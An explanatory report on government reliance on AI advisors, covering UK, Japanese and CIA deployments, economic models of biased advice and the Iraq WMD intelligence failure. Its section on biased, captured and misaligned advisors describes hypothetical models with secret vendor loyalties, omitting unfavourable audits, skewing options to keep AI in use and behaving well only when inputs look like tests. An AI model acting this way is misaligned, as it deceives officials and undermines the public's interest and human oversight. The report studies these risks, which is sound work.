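# Government dependence on AI advisors that may be misaligned, biased or captured

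## What is an AI advisor to government, and how far do states rely on them?

An AI advisor to government is an AI model that officials or ministers use to inform a decision that a person still makes. It may summarise, analyse, draft or recommend. Most are large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Civil servants in many countries use these models for ordinary desk work, such as condensing a long report to a page or turning rough notes into a letter. Much of this is harmless, but some of this work reaches people who set taxes or send troops, and whoever prepares a decision-maker's reading has some influence over the decision. A government that relies on models to prepare that reading has to ask whether the advice serves the public, and whether anyone could tell if it did not.

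The definition excludes software that makes the decision itself, such as a program that stops a benefit payment with no official involved. AlgorithmWatch's *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government’s Decisions?*, a study of official chatbot use in the UK, Germany and Switzerland, mentions Albania's Diella, an "AI minister" for public procurement, which is at best a borderline case. When a tool only advises, its formal role is usually clear. The UK government built an assistant called Redbox for its civil servants. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) stated in *Redbox*, a transparency record of April 2025, that the tool had no place in any decision-making process, and advised users to check its output. The same record lists "aiding in decision-making and policy development" among the benefits. Both statements can be true, because the official makes the decision but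 can only choose from what reached them, and a chatbot's answer already reflects choices about what to show and what to present as consensus.

### From raw documents to the minister

In an invented example, a welfare minister must decide by Friday whether to renew a contract for software that flags benefit claims as suspicious, or let it lapse and hire caseworkers instead. An official has to condense several thousand pages into a two-page briefing for her.

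The official first searches for audits of the software, tribunal rulings, complaints, and what earlier ministers told parliament about it. The UK's Incubator for AI, an engineering team inside government, introduced AI models to this step. Its Lex tool searches legislation back to 1267, and its Parlex tool searched parliamentary debates. The Incubator's *Building better government* reports that Parlex had over 700 active users after it reached the Cabinet Office and the prime minister's office in November 2025.

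The AI advisor then selects which documents the official will read, because the search returns forty and she has time for eight. Graves (2026), in *The Next Counterintelligence Problem Is Artificial*, describes the danger of this in intelligence agencies, where an AI agent (a model that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision) ranks some reports as important and others as noise, and so may narrow the field before the analyst has begun to reason. An official is much less likely to notice that a document was left out than to catch a wrong sentence in a summary.

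There are decent figures for the summary step. Another Incubator tool, Consult, sorts responses to public consultations into themes. According to the UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers' money and delivers greater government efficiency*, Consult sorted more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry in about two hours, for £240, and experts then spent 22 hours checking the results. The government credits the tool with speeding up its decision to abolish Ofwat, the water regulator. Its press release compares Consult's agreement with at least one of two expert groups (83%) with the groups' agreement with each other (55%). This favours Consult, because it had two chances to match and the groups had only one. The F1 score, a standard measure of how well two sets of labels match, gives a fairer comparison. On this measure, where 1 is a perfect match, Consult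 scored 0.79 and 0.82 against the two groups, and the groups scored 0.74 against each other.

*Insights*, the Incubator's collection of evaluations, reports that reviewers made no changes to Consult's suggestions for 64 to 69% of the water responses, so they appear to have started from those suggestions. Automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, would then raise the scores.

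After gathering the evidence, the official sets out options (renew, lapse, renew for one year with an audit), drafts the paper and sends it for sign-off. In Japan, one application now handles most of these steps. On 29 October 2026 the Digital Agency began offering about 180,000 officials a prototype for preparing ministers' answers in parliament (AiSeek, *デジタル庁、約18万人向けに国会答弁作成支援AIの試作版を提供*, 2026). The prototype searches and organises past material, drafts an answer and helps to check it. The agency warns that the output may contain plausible falsehoods.

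At sign-off, officials at the UK's Department for Business and Trade (DBT) can use a Submissions Checker to challenge the argument and evidence in papers going to ministers. *From Redbox to DBT Assist* (Dennen and Chernbumroong, 2026) adds that when an official puts an AI summary into such a paper, the paper carries her own name. A model can therefore be used at every step before the minister's own decision.

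### How a language model learns and takes instructions

A computer first adjusts a language model's billions of internal numbers, its parameters, until the model predicts the next word well across an enormous body of text. The provider, the company that develops the model and controls access to it, then trains it further on example answers and on scores that people or other models give its answers. This makes answers similar to the high-scoring ones more likely. Nobody writes the resulting behaviour down as rules. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) contrasts this with ordinary software, where developers write explicit instructions. If training on skewed material gives a model a leaning, that leaning is somewhere in the parameters, and an inspector cannot find it by reading code.

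Whoever deploys the model can then steer it with text. The provider or the department writes standing instructions, often called a system prompt, which the official usually doesn't see. The official adds a question and pastes in documents, and the reply depends on all of this text. In the DSIT record, Redbox's builders say they put "the thinnest possible wrapper" around models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, because detailed instructions had led to confusing replies. The habits of selection and emphasis in a Redbox summary therefore came largely from training at three American companies and from what the official typed.

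### Biased, captured, misaligned, or just wrong

If the briefing on the fraud software lists 4,000 people as wrongly flagged last year, when the correct figure in the audit is 14,000, that is a factual error. It could do real damage, but anyone with the audit can catch it, and the next error may well point the other way. Bias, capture and misalignment are harder to catch because every sentence in the briefing can be true.

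A biased advisor leans systematically in one direction, whether or not anyone intended it. For example, its training text may have held far more consultants' reports on digital savings than accounts by people who lost their benefits. The briefing then presents the savings as findings and the wrongful flags as "concerns among some groups". This is framing, a choice of wording, order or emphasis that changes how readers understand the same facts. The same lean would appear in briefings on tax or border software, so a patient tester could measure it.

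A captured advisor serves a particular party instead of the public. Suppose the firm that sells the fraud software also supplies the model, and someone has deliberately given the model a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to advance that firm's interests. The briefing could be fair on everything else but omit the two audits that went badly for the firm, even though they would have changed the reader's judgement. It would include a rival vendor's bad audits. The model could also be loyal to a foreign state or a faction inside the government.

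A misaligned advisor pursues aims that neither its developer nor its user intended. For example, training might leave a model with a tendency to keep automated systems, including itself, in use. This tendency would not depend on which vendor won. The model's briefing would include the option of hiring caseworkers, but with a cost at the top of the plausible range and a start date too late to be useful. It would skew its advice in similar ways whenever a decision would reduce the role of AI. Testing may not reveal the problem, because a capable model with such an aim might behave well whenever its input looked like a test.

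The categories overlap. A provider that deliberately trains a political slant into an advisor makes it both biased and captured, and an official could not tell from a single bad briefing which failure had produced it. Fact-checking misses these failures. AlgorithmWatch complains that existing guidance in the countries it studied warns officials about false statements and discrimination but gives them little help with output that is "accurate-but-skewed".

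### How far use has gone

Redbox is the best-documented case. It let officials ask questions about documents marked up to Official Sensitive, and 2,000 people in the Cabinet Office, DSIT and No 10 were using it in February 2025, according to DSIT. The UK government says the number of users peaked at 5,330, while the Incubator gives totals of over 6,000 users, 150,000 chats and 1.3 million messages. The government then dropped Redbox, and the Incubator published a farewell post in October 2025. By then, departments were getting Microsoft's Copilot and similar tools through their existing software deals. Global Government Forum's *UK closes AI pilots amid ‘strategic changes’ to prioritise legacy tech overhaul* (2026) reports a minister's letter that lists Redbox and Parlex among the closed pilots.

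Officials kept using models but moved to commercial ones, in much larger numbers. Horton (2025) reports in *HMRC Launches Largest Government Copilot Rollout* that the tax authority alone began with 32,000 Copilot licences and planned to reach 50,000 in 2026.

Officials who have licences for AI tools may not use them regularly, and surveys give very different pictures of how much officials use AI. Banerjee and Aarne cite an Ernst & Young survey in which 64% of US federal employees used AI daily or several times a week. Blake (2026), in *51% of Public Workers New to AI, InnovateUS Reports*, draws on more than 106,000 responses and reports that 51% of public workers who took a course from the training body InnovateUS had never used generative AI before. People who sign up for a course on AI are more likely than most to be beginners, so both figures could be accurate for their own samples and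 neither may hold for government as a whole.

Japan's Digital Agency surveyed 6,439 officials in August and September 2026 about Gennai, the government's AI system. Among those who used it at least weekly, 71.7% were satisfied, and the agency estimated that they saved an average of 1.83 hours a week (日本時事新聞, *政府の生成AI「源内」、利用者の71.7％が満足*, 2026). Of all respondents, 31.2% used it rarely or never (AiSeek, *71.7% of Gen-nai respondents satisfied*, 2026). Heavy use does not imply trust. In a small survey of 130 Scottish public sector staff, AI tools were in everyday use, but trust in them averaged 4.5 out of 10 (O'Sullivan, *Using it, not trusting it*, November 2026).

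The most important plans are in intelligence. On 9 April 2026 Michael Ellis, deputy director of the CIA, announced AI "co-workers" that would "help draft key judgments" and compare drafts with the agency's standards, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026). He said they would not do the analysts' thinking for them, but key judgments are the headline conclusions of an intelligence assessment, and drafting them seems to be part of the thinking. Ellis also disclosed that the agency had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) goes further and describes the report as having no human involvement. It also reports that the co-workers will be in all of the agency's analytic platforms within two years. Ellis expects officers to manage teams of AI agents within a decade.

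Some leaders consult a chatbot directly, without a civil servant in between. AlgorithmWatch quotes the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, who tried an AI tool for a pension law and found its suggestions astonishing, "even down to specific wording". His digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, told the newspaper *Die Zeit* that he often spends one to two hours a day with chatbots, particularly Claude, to structure his thoughts. He asks for a structure and two or three more ideas, reflects, and repeats this four or five times. In answer to an information request, his ministry denied any use of chatbots in his official role.

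A far larger alleged case remains unproven. In April 2025, observers noticed that the formula behind new US tariffs matched what several chatbots gave when asked how to fix trade deficits. The match suggests that officials may have taken the formula from a chatbot, but it is simple enough that a hurried official could have devised it without one.

### When use becomes dependence

A government department becomes dependent on an AI model when it can no longer do the work, or check it, without the model. A department can use a model every day without depending on it if its staff could still produce the same briefing by hand, though more slowly. This requires analytic capacity, meaning the staff, skill, data and time to work out an answer without the model.

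The end of Redbox is only a weak test of whether officials depend on AI tools. Thousands of officials lost the tool and government carried on, so they did not depend on Redbox itself. But they could use Copilot or Gemini instead, so the closure did not show whether they could have gone back to summarising, searching and comparing texts by hand, which DBT's *Redbox* lists as the earlier way of working.

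Consult shows more clearly how use could turn into dependence. Experts spent 22 hours checking its work on the water review, or about a second and a half per response, so they can hardly have reread everything, though the team did review stakeholders' responses in detail by hand. This is a sensible use of expensive staff. But the government estimates that processing all consultations manually would take 75,000 working days a year, and once departments stop budgeting for those days, they cannot take the work back at short notice. In a smaller exercise with 800 responses, an evaluation in *Insights* found that writing the full report still required reading all of them, so the capacity to do the work manually survived. The Japanese figures also describe use more than dependence, since 1.83 hours is about a twentieth of a working week and most offices could do without a saving of that size.

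One reason to think this will not last is that AI speeds up events. Attackers can exploit software flaws sooner and rival states can plan sooner, so governments have less time to respond. An official who needs three days to read the evidence can't help with a decision due tonight. Governments therefore hand more steps of the chain to models, and then skip checks, because those take human time too. After some years, the people who could have done the work by hand have retired, and their successors never learned how. Governments can become dependent without ever choosing to, because each step is reasonable given the deadline.

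In June 2026, the CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, argued for moving quickly. He told an industry audience that the agency "can't afford to wait for a risk-free approach" because no such approach exists (CIA, *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit*, 2026). The CIA now aims to complete most technology purchases within six months, a process that often took three years or more. Ratcliffe also insisted that only people can decide which path to follow. If he is right about the need for speed, it will put pressure on that commitment, and people may end up only signing off on decisions.

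Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan take a different view in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organisational change. Evidence from government offices gives this argument some support. In October 2025 only 28% of UK civil servants felt confident using AI at work, according to Modern Civil Service's *One Big Thing 'AI for All' is live* (2025), and 19% of the non-users in the InnovateUS data did not know whether they were allowed to use it. The OECD's *Governing with Artificial Intelligence* also finds that governments trail the private sector in using AI. In the OECD's 2023 index, 70% of countries had used AI to improve internal processes and only 33% to improve policy design and implementation, though those figures are now old.

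States will probably come to depend on AI advisors first in cyber defence and military intelligence, where attackers set the deadlines. Dependence will probably grow more slowly in welfare or planning, where parliaments set the timetable for ministers' answers and could extend it. Slow institutions can still become dependent, and a ministry that takes ten years to change how it staffs its analysis may need another ten to rebuild a team it has let go.

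## When can a decision-maker trust an advisor with different aims?

A minister whose department can no longer check a briefing may still have good reason to believe it, provided she understands the advisor's aims. Since the early 1980s, economists have modelled an advisor who knows the facts and a decision-maker who does not, to study how much information the advisor conveys when their aims differ somewhat. They had human advisors in mind, such as lobbyists and civil servants. In most of the models, the decision-maker reasons correctly about probabilities and knows the direction of the advisor's bias. Real ministers often make mistakes about probabilities, and there may be nobody who knows the direction of an AI advisor's bias.

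### Cheap talk

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, considered an advisor whose words cost nothing and whom nobody can check. Economists call this cheap talk. The advisor learns a fact and sends a message, and the decision-maker then acts in a way that affects them both. The authors looked for equilibria, meaning pairs of habits that neither side would gain by changing alone. They proved that in every equilibrium the advisor divides the range of possible facts into intervals and reveals only which interval the truth lies in. Advice can be more precise when the two sides' aims are closer. (Kono and Kandori (2021), in their *Corrigendum*, found errors in the original proof that such equilibria exist and repaired it. The theorem stands.)

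Suppose the welfare minister must decide what share of benefit claims her fraud software should screen. The right share is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. The advisor knows the right share but wants her to pick a share 0.1 higher. Each of them loses the square of the difference between the share she picks and the share they want, so large misses are much worse than small ones.

If the minister believed every number, an advisor who wants a share 0.1 above the right one would add 0.1. She would expect this and subtract 0.1, so the advisor would add 0.2, and soon the numbers would carry no information. But the advisor can still credibly say "low" when the right share is below 0.3 and "high" when it is above. The minister then picks the middle of the interval, which is 0.15 for "low" and 0.65 for "high". If the right share is 0.3, the advisor wants 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both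 of her choices. Below that point the advisor prefers "low", and above it "high". An advisor who wants to move her from 0.15 to 0.25 can't, because the only available exaggeration is "high", which would move her to 0.65.

The minister's expected loss is (0.3³ + 0.7³)/12, or about 0.031. With no advice she would pick 0.5 and lose 1/12, about 0.083, so even this crude advice removes more than 60% of her loss. The vagueness also makes the advisor worse off. Its expected loss is 0.041, compared with 0.01 if the minister could trust it to report the exact truth.

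More messages do not help at this level of disagreement. Wolitzky (2024) shows in *Lecture 4*, part of an MIT course, that each interval must be 4b longer than the one below it, where b is the advisor's bias. With N intervals, the shortest therefore has length 1/N − 2b(N − 1), which must be positive. At b = 0.1, the shortest of three intervals would have a negative length, so at most two are possible. At b = 0.01, up to seven are possible. When b is 0.25 or more, only one is possible, so the advisor can tell the minister nothing useful, however much it knows.

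This bleak result depends on there being a single scale on which the advisor always wants more. Wolitzky also considers a salesman who knows the value of two products and wants to sell one of them, no matter which. He can credibly say which is better, and in the example this raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3 and also benefits the buyer. A misaligned AI advisor that tends to keep automated systems in use, whichever vendor supplies them, would be in a similar position. Its ranking of the vendors might be reliable even though its advice on whether to keep the software would be suspect. But Wolitzky points out that if the advisor cares even slightly which product wins, that preference may determine what it says. The risk is greater with an advisor captured by one vendor, because it strongly prefers that vendor's product.

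### How true statements can mislead

An AI advisor that cites documents is easier to check than one that only makes claims. Suppose it can leave information out but can't lie. If a minister knows its bias, omission shouldn't help it mislead her. Say she knows that a vendor's advisor has all ten audits of the vendor's software. If it shows her six, she should assume the other four are bad. The advisor would then do better to reveal the least bad of the four. The same reasoning applies to the remaining three, and so on, until she can infer even the worst one.

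The argument requires the decision-maker to know how many audits exist, that the advisor found them, and which way it wants to push her. Otherwise, six accurate summaries can still mislead her. *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (2026) includes a version of its model in which only the advisor knows the direction of its own bias. Advisors who lean upwards conceal bad news and advisors who lean downwards conceal good news, so an advisor who stays silent might be concealing either.

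Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) proved in *Bayesian Persuasion* that an advisor can steer a fully rational decision-maker by choosing what to investigate, even if she sees everything the advisor found and knows that it was trying to influence her. Their example involves a prosecutor and a judge, but the same numbers work for an advisor and a minister.

A policy has a 30% chance of being good, and the minister will adopt it if she thinks the chance is at least 50%. Without evidence she would never adopt it, and with a conclusive study she would adopt it 30% of the time. The advisor wants the policy adopted whether or not it is good, so it commissions a weaker study. This study always gives a favourable result if the policy is good, but it also gives one three times in seven if the policy is bad, perhaps because the trial is too short to detect some of the harms. The table shows what happens with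 100 such policies.

| | Favourable result | Unfavourable result |
|---|---|---|
| Good policies (30) | 30 | 0 |
| Bad policies (70) | 30 | 40 |

A favourable result raises the minister's belief from 30% to exactly 50%, so she adopts the policy. This happens 60 times out of 100, and in the other 40 her belief falls to zero. She makes no mistake in her reasoning. Her beliefs across the 100 cases average out to the 30% she started with, and the laws of probability put no other limit on how the advisor can change them.

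The advice doesn't make her decisions any more accurate, though. She is right 70 times out of 100 (adopting 30 good policies and rejecting 40 bad ones), and she would also have been right 70 times if she had ignored the study and rejected everything. The advisor gets the whole benefit, having used only true evidence to double the adoption rate compared with a conclusive study.

Kamenica and Gentzkow's assumptions are strong. The advisor must commit to the study before seeing the result, and the minister must know what kind of study it was. They argue that this is realistic where the law requires disclosure or researchers must register trials in advance, and they prove that no other form of communication would benefit the advisor more. The yes-or-no decision also matters. In their lobbying example, a politician sets policy on a sliding scale, and the lobbyist's best choice is either a fully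 revealing study or no study. They admit that this is hard to reconcile with the evidence that industry-funded studies tend to favour the industry, and suggest that the audience may not be fully rational or that lobbyists may distort the results afterwards.

The minister's best defence is a second source of information, because optimal persuasion leaves her indifferent between yes and no whenever she says yes. Kamenica and Gentzkow note that even a little extra information at that point would help their judge. Suppose an analyst in the minister's department can tell good policies from bad ones only 60% of the time. If the minister follows the analyst whenever the study is favourable, she gets 36 of those 60 decisions right instead of 30. An advisor who expected this check might also have to produce better evidence. So a small amount of analytic capacity can be worth keeping, even if it is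 much weaker than the advisor's.

### Why a known bias can be useful

Calvert (1985), in *The value of biased information*, argued that a rational decision-maker, such as a minister, may do better with a biased advisor than a neutral one, and may even want one who shares her own leaning. The argument holds even if biased advice is no easier to get. Advice is only useful if it can change a decision, and she may change her mind when an advisor who shares her leaning recommends against it.

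A minister might have to decide whether to renew each of 200 contracts. She knows that 140 are worth renewing and 60 are not, but she can't tell which are which, so without advice she renews them all and is right 140 times. If a neutral advisor of modest skill recommends dropping 60% of the bad contracts and 40% of the good ones, the advisor warns her about 36 bad contracts and 56 good ones. The advice is useless because most of the warnings are wrong, so she should still renew every contract.

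An advisor who supports renewal warns the minister only when the evidence is overwhelming, say for 25% of the bad contracts and 5% of the good ones. That makes 15 correct warnings and 7 false ones. She should act on them, and will then be right 148 times. An advisor who opposes renewal might warn her about 57 of the bad contracts but also about 105 of the good ones, and she would learn to ignore him. All three advisors warn about bad contracts at a rate 20 percentage points higher than good ones. They differ in how far they support or oppose renewal, and only the supporter's warnings are worth acting on.

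Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, applied this argument to foreign policy, where a hawk who advises against an attack gives a leader a warning that a neutral advisor can't. Letterie and Swank (1997), in *Learning and signalling by advisor selection*, built a version in which the advisor also acts strategically. In their model, the best advisor has the same leaning as the policymaker, and the policymaker should ignore an advisor who strongly opposes a project she favours. If she also has to persuade parliament, she may prefer an advisor closer to parliament's view and accept slightly worse information.

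This could give ministers a respectable excuse for listening to people who agree with them. *Audi Alteram Partem* (Montanari and Nunnari, 2024) clarifies the limits. In its model, two sources with opposite biases tell the truth when they know it and otherwise report whatever they favour. A rational reader does better with the source that leans her way, unless the opposing source is sufficiently more reliable. In the paper's laboratory experiment, people also tended to choose the source that leaned their way when the two were equally reliable.

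### What changes when the advisor is a language model

Crawford and Sobel assume a strategic advisor, who works out how the minister will interpret each message. Language models do not necessarily behave this way. In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) gave eight models the role of advisor. Each received the true number, a stated bias and a rule that rewarded it for moving the reader's choice upwards by that amount. The theory predicted between two and seven coarse messages, depending on the bias. One model kept breaking the required format, but the others mostly reported the true number plus the bias. Asking them to maximise their payoff or to be honest made almost no difference.

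A reader who knows the bias can subtract it and recover the truth. A reader who takes the numbers at face value still does fairly well. With a bias of 0.1 she loses 0.01, about a third of what she would lose with the strategic advisor. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) cites experiments in which human advisors also tend to reveal more than the theory predicts, while the people they advise sometimes trust biased messages too much and sometimes too little.

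It would be a mistake to rely on this candour. When Hasani Balyani and colleagues told the models how many intervals the equilibrium had, the best of them stated a correct interval in 84 to 99% of its messages, so it can play the strategic game. The experiment gave the models no reason to play it, because the reader was a statistical procedure fitted to each model's own habits, and being vague with such a reader only hurts the advisor. The experiment therefore didn't test what the models would do if vagueness helped them. The researchers also stated the bias in the prompt, whereas a bias that a model picks up in training is not stated anywhere.

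The biggest problem with applying Calvert's result to an AI advisor is that the advisor's lean is unknown. Suppose the minister knows only that her advisor is equally likely to be the enthusiast or the sceptic from the contracts example. Over 400 contracts she would get 184 warnings, and only 72 of them would be right, so she should ignore them all. The enthusiast's warnings are as reliable as before, but she can't tell them from the sceptic's. Calvert's argument therefore fails for an AI advisor until someone has measured its lean.

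Uncertainty about an advisor's bias can sometimes help the decision-maker. *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* (2026) cites earlier models in which she does better when the bias is undisclosed. It adds one in which she gains by randomising how far her aims and the advisor's conflict, as long as both sides learn the result. By the arithmetic above, an advisor with a bias of 0.25 tells the minister nothing. A public coin toss between an advisor with no bias and one with a bias of 0.5 would halve her expected loss, since half the time she would get the exact truth. But setting up the lottery requires knowing the biases, so it is little help to a ministry that has never measured its model's bias.

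Measuring an advisor's lean once may not be enough, because it can vary from one question to the next. Suppose officials find that a model's past estimates on tax ran 0.1 too high, so they start subtracting 0.1 from all its estimates. If the model runs 0.1 too low on border policy, their correction makes the error 0.2 and the loss 0.04, four times the loss from taking the estimate at face value. A human advisor's lean can vary too, but colleagues usually know something about the advisor's career, friends and politics, and can guess where it will show. Officials have much less to go on with a model, because its leans come from training data they have never seen.

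*The Algorithmic Advantage* (2026) proves that an advisor that learns by trial and reward never settles into a stable language with a reader whose aims differ from its own. Officials can more easily learn to interpret a model that stays fixed between updates, but they may have to start again with each new version.

Kamenica and Gentzkow's result carries over to AI advice better than the others. Hasani Balyani and colleagues prefer to treat such advice as cheap talk, because a model responds after seeing the facts and can't commit to a reporting policy that outsiders could verify. That is true of the model, but training has already shaped which facts it tends to report before any official asks a question. A provider could bias that selection once, in advance, much as the prosecutor chooses his investigation. The minister would be worse off than the judge, since she wouldn't know what rule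 had selected her evidence. In the example with 100 policies, she might mistake each favourable briefing for a thorough review, and would then adopt the same 60 policies, confident in all of them although half are bad.

The models discussed so far have one advisor and one decision-maker, while a single AI model may advise many government offices. One clear benefit is that testers can put thousands of questions to the AI and measure its bias far more precisely than they could any human's. But an advisor to many offices can also steer them in a way that it couldn't steer a single minister. *Persuading Voters* (Alonso and Câmara, 2016) shows that someone who controls the evidence can leave every voter worse off by winning over different majorities with different findings.

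Three departments, for example, might vote on a shared computer system that will save one of them £10 million and cost each of the others £8 million, without knowing which one will gain. Each would expect to lose £2 million on average, so all three would vote no. An advisor who wants the system could find out which department will gain, then truthfully name one that won't, choosing at random between the two losers. The other two would then each have an even chance of gaining £10 million or losing £8 million, which is worth £1 million on average, so they would outvote the third. The system would be approved every time, and each department would be worse off on average than if the advisor had said nothing.

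Advice also continues over years, which should help, because a minister can punish an advisor who misleads her. In *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* (2025), which models repeated advice, the decision-maker can still gain something from even an extremely biased advisor, as long as her threats are credible. She might threaten to dismiss a human advisor, but with an AI model the department would have to threaten to cancel the provider's contract. That threat is hardly credible if the department can no longer write its briefings without the model.

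## What does the Iraq weapons failure teach about depending on one source?

Economists' models of advice usually assume an advisor who knows the truth and may want to distort it. In the best-documented case of a government acting on bad advice, most of the advisors believed what they wrote. In October 2002, US intelligence agencies told the president and Congress that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The US and its allies invaded the following March and searched for the weapons without success. Official investigators later read the secret files and interviewed the analysts, so particular claims can be traced from their origin to the speeches that used them.

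### Three weeks in September

A National Intelligence Estimate is the US intelligence agencies' most authoritative joint judgement, and it normally takes months to write. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) notes that the agencies had never written one devoted to Iraq's weapons before Senator Richard Durbin requested it on 9 September 2002. The officers in charge assembled a draft from existing papers, circulated it on 23 September, held one all-day meeting with analysts two days later, and printed the estimate on 1 October. No outside experts reviewed it, and a senior official told the committee that they would only have been "an amen chorus".

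In the estimate, the agencies judged that Iraq could have a nuclear weapon by the end of the decade. They also judged that it had biological weapons and mobile factories for making more, probably held up to 500 tonnes of chemical agents, and was developing drones probably intended to spread biological agents. The WMD Commission, appointed by President Bush and chaired by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb, compared these claims with the results of the post-war search. Its *Case Study*, published in 2005, concludes that all of them were wrong. Almost the only thing the agencies got right was that Iraq had missiles with a longer range than the UN allowed.

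The Senate committee didn't think a longer deadline would have fixed the main errors. Several analysts said that with more time they would have softened the wording but kept the conclusions. One CIA analyst said his colleagues couldn't argue with the text because it came from their own earlier publications. The deadline probably did most of its harm by encouraging people to paste in old judgements without rechecking the evidence for them.

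### Curveball

The claim about mobile factories came almost entirely from one man, an Iraqi chemical engineer codenamed Curveball. He was seeking asylum in Germany, where the foreign intelligence service, the BND, questioned him and passed the results to the US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA). Between January 2000 and September 2001, the DIA sent out almost 100 reports based on his account. He described several mobile units, one of which had supposedly been making biological agents since 1997.

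Nobody on the American side established whether the source, known as Curveball, was telling the truth. The DIA branch that handled his reports told the WMD Commission that it was only a "conduit" and that checking was the analysts' job. The analysts could check whether his story was consistent and technically plausible, and it was, but they couldn't question him. The Germans refused access. They said that he would not speak to Americans, and also that he spoke no English. The only American official who met him before the war, in May 2000, thought he seemed hungover and found that he spoke excellent English.

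In the estimate, the agencies attributed their claims about the mobile factories to multiple sources. The three sources besides Curveball had each supplied a single report. One recanted in 2003. Another came from an Iraqi exile group, and the DIA had issued a notice in May 2002 that he was a fabricator. But it never recalled his report or attached the notice to it, so analysts had to remember the warning, and by July his claims were circulating again.

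Even the technical confirmation was doubtful. A CIA memo of December 2002 listed, as a point in Curveball's favour, that US contractors had replicated his design and "it works". Milton Leitenberg, an arms control expert, later investigated this claim and concluded that the contractors had apparently produced only drawings, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

Several reports justify more confidence when they come from independent sources. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that the factories exist, and that each report is twice as likely to appear if they exist as if they don't. Four reports should raise her belief to 94% if they are independent, but only to 67% if three of them add no new information.

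Curveball also affected judgements on subjects he had not described. A senior chemical weapons analyst told the commission that he and his colleagues had been starting to think Iraq had few chemical weapons. Curveball's reports on biological weapons led them back towards their earlier view, because they reasoned that a government hiding one kind of weapon was probably hiding the other.

There were several warnings about Curveball. In 2001 two foreign intelligence services pointed out that satellite images showed a wall across the route his trucks supposedly took, but analysts speculated that it might be a temporary structure meant to deceive them. In April 2002 another foreign service wrote that parts of his behaviour were typical of fabricators, though it was inclined to believe much of his reporting. That autumn a CIA division chief asked a German representative over lunch for access to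 Curveball. The representative replied that Curveball was "crazy" and might be inventing things, and added that the German service would deny this if asked officially.

The division chief says he passed this on but thought it was "no big deal", because he assumed there were other sources and could not imagine that Curveball was "it". The analysts who knew how much depended on Curveball mostly believed Curveball's claims.

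The two sides finally debated Curveball's reliability at a meeting on 19 December 2002. A CIA operations officer said that nobody had properly vetted him, and the leading biological weapons analyst said that his reports were detailed, accurate and corroborated. The official who had called the meeting sided with the analyst, whom he regarded as the master of the case, and played down the doubts in his written summary. The division chief says he then warned the CIA's deputy director, John McLaughlin, and mentioned the problem to its director, George Tenet, the night before Secretary of State Colin Powell addressed the UN. McLaughlin doesn't remember any such warning, and Tenet denies that they discussed it. The commission couldn't settle who was right, but found that people softened the criticism as they passed it up the agency and when they put it in writing. Powell spent days removing doubtful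 material from his speech, but it still included the claim about mobile factories when he delivered it to the Security Council on 5 February 2003.

After the invasion, CIA analysts learned that Curveball had lost his job in 1995, the year the secret programme supposedly began, and that he had been abroad during a fatal accident he claimed to have witnessed. The CIA first questioned him in March 2004 and withdrew his reports that May. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a ‘Curveball’*, analysts who had urged the agency to admit its mistake lost their jobs.

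### The aluminium tubes

The nuclear judgement depended mainly on high-strength aluminium tubes Iraq had been trying to buy. The CIA and the DIA thought they were for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. The Department of Energy, which had the government's main nuclear expertise, thought they were more likely for rockets, and the State Department's intelligence bureau agreed. The dissenters were right. The tubes had exactly the same dimensions and alloy as those in a rocket Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996.

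The purpose of the tubes was a technical question that the CIA could have investigated further. In early September 2002, one of its officers suggested getting the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied. The agency declined because it had already decided that the tubes were for centrifuges. It also tested the tubes without inviting the Energy Department. "We were trying to prove some things that we wanted to prove," an analyst told the Senate committee. When Iraq said that the tubes were for rockets, analysts called this a cover story and took it as further evidence of a nuclear purpose.

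The estimate included the dissents, but "most agencies" is a poor guide to expert opinion. Four agencies accepted the centrifuge theory, including two that specialise in intercepts and satellite images and do not weigh all the evidence. Of the four agencies that did weigh all the evidence, two accepted the theory and two dissented.

The Energy Department still agreed with the majority that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, but it relied on other evidence, including reports that Iraq had sought uranium from Niger, which turned out to come from forged documents. The CIA and the DIA gave the Niger reports little weight and would not have reached their conclusion without the tubes. The agencies therefore reached the same conclusion while each side doubted much of the other's evidence, and a reader who only counted how many agencies agreed would have missed this.

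### How the doubts disappeared

Some doubts were easy to miss in the classified estimate. Its opening summary stated flatly that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, although analysts later said the body of the text was more careful. The agencies admitted only on page 13 of about 90 that they knew less about the nuclear programme than they had before the 1991 Gulf War.

The public paper that the CIA's director released on 4 October 2002 left out more. These are some of the differences the Senate committee found when it compared the two texts.

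| Subject | Classified estimate | Public paper |
|---|---|---|
| Biological agents | "We judge" that Iraq has some | Iraq has some and could use them, "including potentially against the U.S. Homeland" |
| Chemical stockpile | Probably 100 to 500 tonnes, but "we have little specific information" | Probably "a few hundred metric tons" |
| Aluminium tubes | The Energy Department thinks they are probably not part of the nuclear programme | "Some" specialists think they are probably for conventional weapons |
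| Drones | The Air Force thinks their main role is probably reconnaissance | Most analysts think they are probably for biological weapons |

The official in charge of the public paper told the committee that he had asked the drafters to avoid "we" because he didn't know which part of government would publish the paper, and readers might wonder who "we" were. But deleting "we judge" made opinions read as facts. The agencies left out the dissenters' names because they didn't want to help Iraq choose a plausible cover story.

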